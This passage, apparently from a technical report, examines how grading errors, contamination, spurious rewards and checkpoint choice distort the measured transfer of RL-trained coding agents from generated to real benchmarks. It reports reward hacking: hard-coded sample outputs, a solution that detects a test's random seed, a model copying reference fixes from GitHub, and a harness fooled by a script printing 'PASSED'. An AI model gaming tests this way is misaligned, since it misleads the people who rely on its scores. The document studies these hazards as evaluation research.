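| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The level gap on single attempts grew from 1.0 points at step 150 to 14.2 points at step 450. A team could report a narrow gap by choosing step 150, the best single-attempt score by choosing step 450, or the widest range of solved problems by choosing the model from before training.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest real-world score also biases that score upward. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each one's measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 2.3 points above the true value on average. The score on generated tasks isn't inflated this way, so the gap looks narrower and the transfer ratio looks higher than they are. If the model's true gain on real tasks is 2 points, the reported gain would be more than double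 that on average. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also warns against picking the best run after seeing the results.

Running the chosen checkpoint again on the same tasks removes the luck of the first run, but the checkpoint may still happen to suit those tasks. It is safer to fix the training step in advance or to choose the checkpoint using a separate set of real tasks. Averaging over several checkpoints, as Wang did, is a good way to compare two training methods, but the average is not the score of any single model that someone could use.

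## Can the tests themselves create or hide a gap?

Every score so far counts a task as solved when its tests pass, but tests can accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one. If these errors are more common on one test set than on the other, the scores can differ even when the model is equally good at both, or match when it is not.

### How grading errors change a score

Let p be the share of tasks that the model truly solves, a the share of its wrong solutions that the tests accept, and b the share of its right solutions that they reject. Then

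observed score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The first term counts right solutions that pass, and the second counts wrong solutions that pass. Suppose a model solves 50% of the tasks in each set. The generated tests accept 10% of its wrong solutions, the real tests reject 30% of its right ones, and there are no other grading errors.

```
generated score = 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55
real score      = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.0 = 0.35
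```

The entire 20-point level gap comes from the grading. Grading errors can also hide a gap. If a model correctly solved 60% of generated tasks and 40% of real ones, but the tests for the real tasks accepted a third of its wrong solutions, it would score 60% on both.

Test errors distort gains less than they distort scores. If a and b stay the same during training, the observed gain is the true gain multiplied by (1 − a − b). In the first example, a true rise from 30% to 50% on both sets would appear as a gain of 18 points on generated tasks and 14 on real ones. The gain gap would be 4 points instead of zero, and the transfer ratio would be 0.78 instead of 1.

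The error rates may change, however, because they depend on the solutions as well as the tests. A test with three inputs catches careless guesses but misses a program that handles only those three inputs. Suppose training leaves the model's true success rate unchanged at 50% but raises the share of its wrong answers that pass from 10% to 30%. Its score on the generated tasks then rises from 55% to 65%.

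### When training rewards wrong programs

RLVR could cause this change. A wrong program that passes the tests earns the same reward as a right one, so the update makes both more likely. If every passing program in a group is wrong, the update makes only wrong programs more likely.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect by training two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 exercises from MBPP. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred automatically generated tests per exercise. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

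The model trained with the weaker tests earned 8.4 points more reward during training. When both models were graded on new exercises with the larger test set, that model scored 0.2 points lower (90% interval from 0.7 lower to 0.4 higher). Comparing training reward with held-out scores would therefore have shown a much wider gap for this model, even though the two were about equally good.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. About 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as additional tests that rejected correct code or used inputs the exercise did not allow. Part of the 8.4 points is therefore due to mistakes in the additional tests.

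The model does not seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that were false passes did not grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong answers. Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the model was already making. Two other small models gave similar results, but 400 steps on short exercises are weak evidence about longer training of stronger models.

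Some models cheat after training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on competition-style LeetCode problems. After RLVR, 10% to 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. The hidden tests determine whether this raises a benchmark score. *X-Coder* (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning on synthetic competition problems and manually inspected 700 of its answers to LiveCodeBench problems. Sixty contained a cheat, usually hard-coded outputs for the sample inputs, and 59 of those failed every hidden test. Such cheating would raise the score on generated tasks if their checks reused the samples in the prompt, but would add almost nothing on real tasks with good hidden tests.

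Weak checks also affect generated repository tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) studied solutions to bugs inserted by SWE-smith. Another team had used these solutions for supervised training because they passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of them alongside the correct fixes, and 19.4% behaved differently from the fix in a case that the bug report described. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the solutions to be wrong. One solution checked for the test's random seed and returned answers from a table, which reinforcement learning on the same tasks would have rewarded in full.

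### How often do wrong patches pass real tests?

The tests in real benchmarks can also miss faults. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for faults in passing patches from five benchmarks. For each patch, one model writes new tests based on the task's instructions and keeps only those that the reference solution passes. If the patch fails one of these tests, a second model decides whether the instructions required the tested behaviour. Of 4,487 passing patches, 34.4% failed at least one valid new test.

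The table shows three of the benchmarks. DeepSWE is a set of newly written engineering tasks, not the model DeepSWE-Preview discussed earlier. The last column is an estimate of a, the share of wrong attempts that passed, counting every attempt that failed the original tests as wrong.

| Benchmark | Attempts that passed | Passes judged wrong (%) | Wrong attempts that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
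| SWE-bench Verified | 805 of 1,000 | 7.6 | 24 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 of 1,462 | 29.2 | 24 |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 of 6,236 | 43.5 | 27 |

SWE-bench Verified's tests let through about the same share of wrong attempts as the other two. It looks far more reliable when measured by the share of passes that were wrong, but that share is lower mainly because the model solved more of its tasks. Correcting scores with the formula above requires the share of wrong attempts that passed (the last column), while audits usually publish the share of passes that were wrong (the column before it).

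The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. Rajan compared 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches with the reference solutions, and 40% behaved differently on a requirement stated in the instructions. After several model reviews, however, Rajan counted only 12 patches, or 0.9%, as confirmed errors. The two audits covered different models and attempts, but much of the difference between 0.9% and 43.5% probably comes from how strictly each defined an error. An audit of both generated and real tasks should use the same definition for both, because different definitions could create a gap.

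### OpenAI's two audits

A benchmark can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in 59.4% of those audited. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in another 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

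One task asks for a change to Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, so that it reads type hints. The original developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the task description does not mention. A programmer who solves the problem with a different function name fails at that import, before any test runs.

OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may include more. Even 16% is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated.

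METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found far fewer unfair rejections when it had maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects review failed patches for 27 issues. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one of the issues. The patches came from older models, whose failed patches are more often actually wrong. As models improve, the faulty tasks make up a larger share of those they still fail, so the score on real tasks may level off while the score on generated tasks continues to rise.

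OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted that recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In a separate review, with five engineers per task, 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

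Some tests were too strict, some prompts left out requirements that the tests enforced, and other prompts pointed towards the wrong behaviour. But OpenAI also found tests that covered too little and so let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. We therefore cannot tell from the 30% total how far a score is wrong, or even whether it is too high or too low.

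Dan, Da and colleagues published a repaired version in October (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026), fixing 391 tasks and removing 89. The last column of the table shows how each fault usually affected the original score.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired or removed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or environment | 247 | Too low |
| Requirement missing from the instructions | 141 | Too low |
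| Tests that miss part of the change | 34 | Too high |
| Instructions that give away the solution | 22 | Too high |
| Instructions that contradict the tests | 15 | Too low |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

The total of 480 is much larger than OpenAI's because it includes small repairs, such as running only the relevant tests instead of a project's whole test suite. On the 642 tasks that remain, the best system, Claude Opus 5, solves 99.4%. Faulty tasks probably accounted for much of the weakness that the strongest models still seemed to have on this benchmark.

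The repaired tests still accept some wrong solutions. Rajan asked a model to attack 100 of the repaired tasks, and for 23 of them it found a wrong patch that passed. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries in general but only looked up the 16 queries in the tests. These were deliberate attacks, so ordinary attempts would produce such patches less often. But training also rewards a model for finding any patch that passes.

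### Contamination

Real tasks from public repositories may also have been in the model's training data. In the February audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns to see what they remembered of SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identifier. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

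Contamination affects the level gap and the gain differently. Suppose a model scores 60% on generated tasks after training. On real tasks it has never seen, training raises its success rate from 20% to 40%. Now suppose it has memorised the solutions to a fifth of the real test set. The table shows three possibilities, in percentages and percentage points.

| | Real score before | Real score after | Gain | Level gap after |
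|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Uses its memory before and after training | 36 | 52 | 16 | 8 |
| Uses its memory only after training | 20 | 52 | 32 | 8 |

In the second row, the model solves the memorised tasks before training, so it cannot improve on them. The gain is therefore too small, and transfer looks worse than it is. In the third row, the model has memorised the solutions before training but can't submit them, perhaps because it writes badly formatted commands, as Golubev and colleagues' base model often did. Reinforcement learning fixes the formatting, and the recalled solutions count as part of the gain. The level gap is the same in both rows, so a researcher cannot use it to tell which of these happened.

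Contamination of the generated tasks can make the level gap look wider than it is. A language model that writes tasks may reproduce well-known exercises that the trained model has already seen, which inflates the trained model's score on the generated tasks.

A model can also pass a faulty test from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced it. Without that knowledge, a solution that correctly followed the description could easily have failed. Removing the contamination but keeping the faulty test would therefore make the score understate the model's ability.

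A model can also find the answer during the test. While preparing their new version, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points on a benchmark of 731 tasks. If reinforcement learning taught a model to search more persistently, some of its gain could come from such copying.

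### Does a sound benchmark represent daily work?

Even with perfect tests and no contamination, a benchmark's tasks may differ from those people give to coding agents. GitHub issues are usually more complete than everyday requests. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 718 opening requests from real sessions between developers and agents. In 88% of these requests, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with minor details such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were that sparse.

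They then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests, leaving the code and tests unchanged. All seven models they tested scored lower, by 4.0 to 8.0 points and by 6.4 on average. Scores fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and by 3.7 on new features. One model moved from fourth place to second.

Kim and colleagues used four of the models to trace the loss to particular kinds of missing information. A casual writing style made no consistent difference, and neither did leaving out the steps to reproduce a bug or details of the user's system. But success fell by 8.0 points when bug reports left out what the program should have done. For new features, leaving out the reason for the request lowered success by 3.4 points on average.

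Part of the drop may be a grading error. Kim and colleagues removed some requirements from the request, but the tests still enforced them, so a model could fail after making a choice the user would have accepted. In a real session, the model could also have asked the user about the missing requirements. The seven models did not include the strongest available. The study also did not compare any model before and after reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether training on generated tasks that state every requirement makes a model worse at handling vague requests.

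Developers also ask for much more than bug fixes and features. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) analysed 4,782 sessions in JetBrains programming tools. Bug fixes accounted for about 26% of requests and new features for 19%, but together they make up 94% of SWE-Bench Pro. Developers also asked agents to explain code, plan changes, review work and run programs, and often moved between kinds of request within a session.

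The detailed analysis covers only sessions with three or more messages, which were a third of the total. About half of all sessions had just one message, so a benchmark that gives the agent a single request is not unrealistic in itself. When Slinko and colleagues split 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into several successive messages, the cost of running the agent roughly doubled, but success rates did not consistently rise or fall. They also found that three public collections of sessions differed in their mix of requests. They conclude that no single benchmark can be realistic for everyone, and that benchmark builders should say whose work their benchmark is meant to represent.

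Benchmarks for the same kind of task can differ greatly. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared the reference solutions to 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks. They measured how widely each change was spread across a project, how much code it added relative to what it removed, and how central the affected code was. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym, which both consist mainly of fixes to GitHub issues. One benchmark for new features includes only changes to existing functions, while another removes at least 100 lines of code for the agent to restore. A gain on one might not appear on the other.

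### Would maintainers accept the patches?

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than project maintainers apply. METR had four maintainers from three projects review AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified issues without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had originally merged, and accepted 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for this baseline, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Some patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

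If maintainers would accept half of the passing patches both before and after training, a six-point gain on the benchmark would mean about three more acceptable patches per hundred tasks. But training might change that share. RLVR with a pass-or-fail reward gives no credit for readable code, so quality could fall as the score rises. Quality could also improve, since Mehta and colleagues' model added far fewer lines per patch on SWE-Bench Pro after training, which reviewers might prefer. Finding out would require reviewing patches from a model before and after training.

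METR does not treat its result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write more acceptable code.

Maintainers also make mistakes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement by the study's standard, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Acceptance by a maintainer is therefore only a partial check, though it is closer to the goal than a passing test.

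### The case for repository benchmarks

Despite these faults, repository benchmarks remain the most practical way to measure transfer. Measuring a gain requires testing the model on the same tasks before and after training, and daily work rarely repeats tasks. If a team gave developers a newly trained model and counted how many bugs they fixed, the bugs and the developers' habits would change along with the model. A benchmark lets the team keep everything except the model constant.

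Researchers can also check a benchmark in ways they can't check a user's impression. OpenAI, Dan and colleagues, and Rajan found so many faults because the tasks, tests and reference solutions were available to inspect and run. Once someone finds a faulty task, everyone can remove it and recalculate their scores.

Models can also be compared with each other, provided that the conditions match. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in two harnesses. The larger model led by 12.2 points in a plain command-line harness and by 4.0 points in OpenAI's own Codex. Both results are repeatable, but each applies only to the harness in which it was measured.

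### Checks before using a real-world set

The studies above suggest several checks for anyone who plans to measure transfer on a repository benchmark.

1. Run the reference solution and an empty patch through the grader several times. The reference should always pass and the empty patch should always fail, as Dan and colleagues confirmed for all 642 tasks in their repaired set.
2. Read the tasks that strong models keep failing, and look for tests that enforce something the instructions leave out. When Dan and colleagues repaired an instruction, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution. They kept the repair only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests.
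3. Examine a random sample of passing solutions from before and after training, on both the generated and the real tasks. Run any new test on the reference solution first. In Rajan's experiment, 62% of the tests that a model wrote to block wrong patches also failed the correct one.
4. Block the agent's access to the internet, remove the fix from the project's version history, and grade the final patch in a clean copy of the environment. In the original SWE-Bench Pro harness, an agent could earn full credit by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED".
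5. Ask the model to recall the fixes, and compare its gain with the gain on tasks published after its training data ends.
6. Recalculate all four scores without the faulty tasks. Decide which tasks to drop before looking at which ones the trained model solved, because dropping mainly its failures would inflate its gain.
7. Repeat part of the test with shorter requests, before and after training. Leave out tasks whose hidden tests depend on details that the shorter request no longer contains.
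8. Compare the benchmark's reference solutions with changes the team has recently made to its own software, including how many files they touch and how much code they add. Then ask the people who maintain that software whether they would merge a sample of the model's passing patches.

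## When does a gap show overfitting to the generator?

A model can do well on generated tasks and badly on real ones without having overfitted to the generator. Even when the tests are sound and the gap is too large to be chance, it has four possible causes. For an agent trained to repair inserted bugs, real issues may be harder, with more code to read and more files to change. They may require knowledge that no training task contained, such as how a particular database handles time zones. They may be presented differently, as a rambling complaint instead of a list of failing tests. Finally, the agent may have overfitted by learning habits that help only on generated tasks. If every inserted bug sits in a single function, for example, the agent can learn to submit as soon as it has changed one function, and it will then only partly repair a fault that spans three files.

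Only the last of these, the bad habit, is overfitting. Difficulty, missing knowledge and an unfamiliar format would lower the real score even of a model that had never trained on the generator, whereas a bad habit makes the model lose an ability or fail to learn one. A clearer prompt may fix a format problem, and new kinds of task may supply missing knowledge, but an overfitted model needs a different generator or less training on the present one. Seven controls help to distinguish the causes, though each misses some cases.

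### Starting from the untrained model

The easiest control is to subtract the gap that existed before training. This gives the gain gap described earlier and keeps researchers from attributing a fixed difference in difficulty to training.

Subtracting one gain from the other is misleading when scores are near 0% or 100%. Suppose a model goes from 85% to 97% on generated tasks and from 30% to 36% on real ones. The gain gap is only 6 points, but the model has eliminated four fifths of its failures on generated tasks and less than a tenth on real ones.

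The untrained model also needs a fair test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark when they put the questions in the official chat template, a fixed message layout that this base model had not learned to use. Much of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results for the same models, and found discrepancies. They argue that a real improvement in reasoning should at least beat the gain from a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. Testing the untrained model with its best available prompt, on both generated and real tasks, removes much of the effect of format.

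Two models with the same starting score can learn very different amounts from the same training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 that both solved 3.5% of a set of generated arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. A small gain may reflect the starting model rather than the tasks.

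### Following both scores through training

The clearest sign of overfitting is a real-world score that falls while the score on generated tasks keeps rising. Hard tasks and missing knowledge can keep a score low, but they don't change during training, so they can't make it fall. In an example from outside coding, an agent got worse at a simulated shop after training in a grid world.

A fall in the score on an outside test should persist over several checkpoints and exceed the paired standard error before it counts as evidence of overfitting. If training taught the model to take more turns, a fixed turn limit may be cutting off attempts that would have succeeded, and a retest with a higher limit would show whether it is. A fall on every outside test, including tests unrelated to software, would suggest that the training procedure made the model worse in general.

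A flat real-world score is much weaker evidence of overfitting. The score could also stay flat because the real tasks were beyond the model's reach from the start, or because the generator taught a skill those tasks don't need. A rising score doesn't rule out a problem with the generator either, since the model might have improved faster if trained on other tasks.

Researchers can also examine single updates. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained models on six subjects and estimated how an update from one subject would affect the others. Suppose g is the gradient (the direction of change that training computes) from a batch of generated tasks, h is the gradient from a batch of real ones, and η is the size of the step. Then

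change in the loss on real tasks ≈ −η × (g · h)

A positive product g · h means that the update should help with real tasks, and a negative one means that it should hurt. Yang and colleagues used this signal to choose which subject to train on next, and it added less than 1% to the running time. Nobody appears to have used it to diagnose a task generator, but it could show when updates stop helping and start to hurt. The estimate holds only for small steps, and it requires real tasks that the model sometimes solves.

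### Changing the training tasks

Researchers can estimate how much a narrow set of training tasks lowers real-world performance by varying the set while holding compute constant. One run might use 100,000 tasks from a single family and another 1,000 tasks from each of 100 families, with the same number of steps. If the broader run gets a higher real-world score, the narrow set was limiting the model's performance. Varying the number of tasks within each family tests whether the model has memorised particular tasks.

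Compute has to stay constant because a larger collection of tasks otherwise also means more training. Cobbe and colleagues trained every Procgen agent for 200 million steps, whether it had 100 levels or 100,000. In many of the games, once the collection passed a certain size, adding levels raised even the score on the training levels. They attribute this to the spread of levels acting as a curriculum. More variety can therefore help both by supplying more tasks of a useful difficulty and by discouraging narrow habits, and these effects can't be separated using the real-world score alone.

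The choice of tasks matters as well as their number. With equal training budgets, Yang and colleagues found that training on questions about tables raised a model's score on simulation problems by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised it by only 5.0. Training on a uniform mix of all six subjects did better on every subject than training on any one of them. That result isolates the effect of variety only if the mix involved no more training in total than each single subject did.

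Results may also depend on the starting model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, studied RLVR in a simplified setting and found that it succeeds only when the base model already assigns enough probability to the desired behaviour. Adding task families may do nothing for a model that can't yet solve any of their tasks. It also can't reveal a habit that every family rewards. If every template states its requirements in full, training on a hundred of them will teach the model to expect complete instructions, just as training on one does.

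A more direct control is to train a second copy of the model on real tasks, with the same compute, and give both copies the same real-world test:

cost of using generated tasks = real score after training on real tasks − real score after training on generated tasks

If a copy of the model trained on generated tasks and a copy trained on human data both reach 30% on real tasks, the generated tasks were as good for training as the human data, however wide the gap between generated and real scores. Wei and colleagues' self-play experiment came close to this design, and the copy trained on generated bugs did better than the one trained on human data.

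The accuracy of this comparison depends on the real training set. If there are few real tasks, the second copy will train on each one many times and may memorise them, which makes the generated tasks look better than they are. If the real training tasks come from the same repositories as the test, the generated tasks will look worse than they are.

A positive gap is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned bad habits from the generated tasks, or those tasks may merely have left out useful knowledge. Training a third copy of the model on all the real tasks and then on generated ones could help distinguish the two. If the generated tasks only lack something, adding them should do little harm. If the third copy ends up worse than the copy trained only on real tasks, despite its extra training, the generated tasks are doing damage.

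### Rewards that carry no information

Some of the gain from reinforcement learning may not come from learning to solve the training tasks. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* how large this part can be. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics questions for 300 steps and changed only the reward between runs. In one run, each answer had a 50% chance of receiving a reward of 1. In another, the model received a reward for putting anything in the final-answer box. In a third, it received a reward only for matching a label known to be wrong. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

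| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Format only | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain on MATH-500 that correct rewards did. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse.

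Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Answers containing code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest, and training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to about 90% or more. In the revised version of their paper, they attribute the effect to the training method's limit on each update. Wu and colleagues give an example in which one update can change the probability of a token by at most 20%. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach the upper limit at 1.02, which is impossible, so the limit never stops it from rising. A token at 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and the random pushes up and down roughly cancel. Training therefore makes the model more likely to write what it was already likely to write.

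Wu and colleagues think the answers Qwen was likely to write on MATH-500 were memorised. When they tested the models on newly generated arithmetic, where memory can't help, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that spurious rewards lead Qwen models to retrieve stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disagrees. It calculates that the limit on updates is too weak to act as a learning signal, and it reports gains from random rewards in Llama models too. Its explanation is that a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers, so a random reward reinforces fewer of them. However, its experiments also relied mainly on MATH-500.

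The latest evidence makes contamination unlikely to be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues trained a series of OLMo-2 checkpoints on generated arithmetic problems with random rewards. At one checkpoint early in the final phase of pre-training, the average score rose from 13.5% to 40.3%, and four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Random rewards also produced gains on short Python exercises at the later checkpoints. In another experiment, they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem but replaced the problem with random tokens. One of the 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no score rose above 23%.

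These gains are erratic. Across 12 checkpoints from the same phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and gains exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. Wu and colleagues used different models and show only two random-reward trials for each set of problems, so they could easily have missed an effect like this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, calls the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and limits on updates.

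A study of transfer can use the method without settling the dispute, by repeating the training with a random or format-only reward over several seeds and measuring the gain on both test sets. If most of the gain on real tasks remains, the model did not get it by learning to solve the generated tasks, and the transfer ratio doesn't measure transfer. If the format-only run reproduces most of the gain on generated tasks but little of the gain on real ones, much of the gap comes from the model learning the generator's format.

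The effect may be small for code models. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, trained several models on difficult coding problems with different rewards. The table shows changes in percentage points for two of them. HumanEval, like MBPP, consists of short exercises.

| Model | Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
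| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Format only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Passing tests | 3.1 | 2.7 | −0.6 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | Format only | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | Passing tests | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The format reward had almost no effect on either model, and rewarding correct programs helped only slightly more, by at most 3.1 points, or about five exercises. Rewarding code in which an automatic checker found no faults, without running it, raised Qwen2.5-Coder's MBPP score by 3.7 points, more than rewarding correct programs did. Both models had already learned to follow instructions, so they had little left to learn about format. An agent that still writes badly formed commands could gain much more from a format reward.

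### Looking for memorised tasks

A team that trained the model can check for memorised tasks by comparing the model's scores on the training tasks and on new tasks from the same generator and settings. Outsiders often don't know the training tasks. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* points out that earlier detection methods covered only pre-training and supervised training. Those methods look for text to which the model gives an unusually high probability, but in RLVR the model writes its own answers, so there is no fixed text to look for.

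Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, use a different clue. RLVR makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, and the effect is stronger for prompts it trained on. Their Min-kNN Distance starts from m answers to one prompt:

```
D(i, j)   =  edits needed to turn answer i into answer j,
             divided by the length of the longer one
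NN(i)     =  the smallest D(i, j) over all other answers j
Min-kNN   =  the average of the k smallest values of NN
```

Suppose the nearest-neighbour distances of four answers are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. With k = 2, the result is 0.1, a low value that suggests the model trained on this prompt. The method needs only the model's answers.

This measure is too weak to settle individual cases. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a randomly chosen training prompt got a lower value than a randomly chosen unseen one 70% of the time on average across eight models, with a range from 57% to 80%. Guessing would give 50%. For the four publicly released models tested, the unseen prompts came from different sources than the training prompts, so part of the difference may reflect the type of problem. Training also affects answers to unseen prompts. Between steps 50 and 200 of one run, the number of reasoning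 fragments that recurred across answers rose from 840 to 3,476 on unseen prompts, compared with 856 to 4,673 on training prompts.

Wu and colleagues used a simpler memory test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of newer problems, both models scored zero. They report similar signs of memorisation for Qwen2.5 on LiveCodeBench. For generated tasks, the prompt should stop just before the random parameters, because any model that has learned the template can complete its fixed wording.

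When a model's training corpus is public, researchers can search it. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for OLMo 2 and sorted the model's answers by whether the training data contained the question and whether the answer was right. Correct answers to unseen questions are evidence of generalisation, while the other correct answers may come from memory.

None of these tests detects the kind of overfitting that matters most with an unlimited generator. A model that sees each task only once has little chance to memorise any of them, but it can still learn a habit that raises its reward across the whole family of generated tasks.

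### Predicting the real score from other models

The last control compares the trained model with many others. Models that do better on one test usually do better on related ones, so a set of reference models gives an expected real-world score for any score on generated tasks. Taori and colleagues introduced this approach for image classifiers in 2020, and a team led by John Miller developed it further in 2021. If g is the generated score and r the real one, the researcher fits a line to the reference models, here on the log-odds scale, and calculates

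log-odds of the predicted real score = a + b × (log-odds of g)

effective robustness = r − predicted real score

A negative value means that the model does worse on real tasks than other models with the same score on generated tasks. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applied the method to language models, using their scores on a reading test, SQuAD, to predict their average scores on other sets of questions. The method's main advantage over using the untrained model's gap is that it accounts for how the difference in difficulty changes as models improve.

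Golubev and colleagues trained a coding agent on real GitHub tasks from SWE-rebench. In their published scores, the later May batch can serve as the in-distribution set and SWE-bench Verified as the outside test. Fitting the line to their six reference models gives a = 0.33 and b = 1.38. The line predicts SWE-bench Verified scores of 10.8% before training and 37.3% after it, and the actual scores were 11.4% and 39.0%. Both differences are smaller than the effect of a single May task, so there is no sign that the model overfitted to SWE-rebench.

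Six models are very few for fitting a line, and the method assumes that none of them trained on the generator or memorised the real test. A negative value also doesn't identify the cause. A model that learns the generator's answer format scores higher on the generated test without getting worse at real tasks, so it falls below the line just as an overfitted model does.

### Two models with the same gap

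An invented example shows why the controls are useful. Models A and B train on tasks from different generators. Both improve from 40% to 80% on new tasks from their own generator and from 20% to 26% on the same 500 real tasks. Both therefore have a level gap of 54 points, a gain gap of 34 points and a transfer ratio of 0.15. The table shows the results of the controls as percentages.

| Control | Model A | Model B |
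|---|---|---|
| Real score at steps 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 | 20, 22, 24, 25, 26 | 20, 29, 34, 31, 26 |
| Real score with ten times as many families, equal compute | 27 | 35 |
| Real score after equal training on real tasks | 28 | 38 |
| Generated and real scores with a format-only reward | 65 and 24 | 43 and 21 |
| Score on the training tasks themselves | 81 | 82 |
| Real score predicted from reference models | 27 | 37 |

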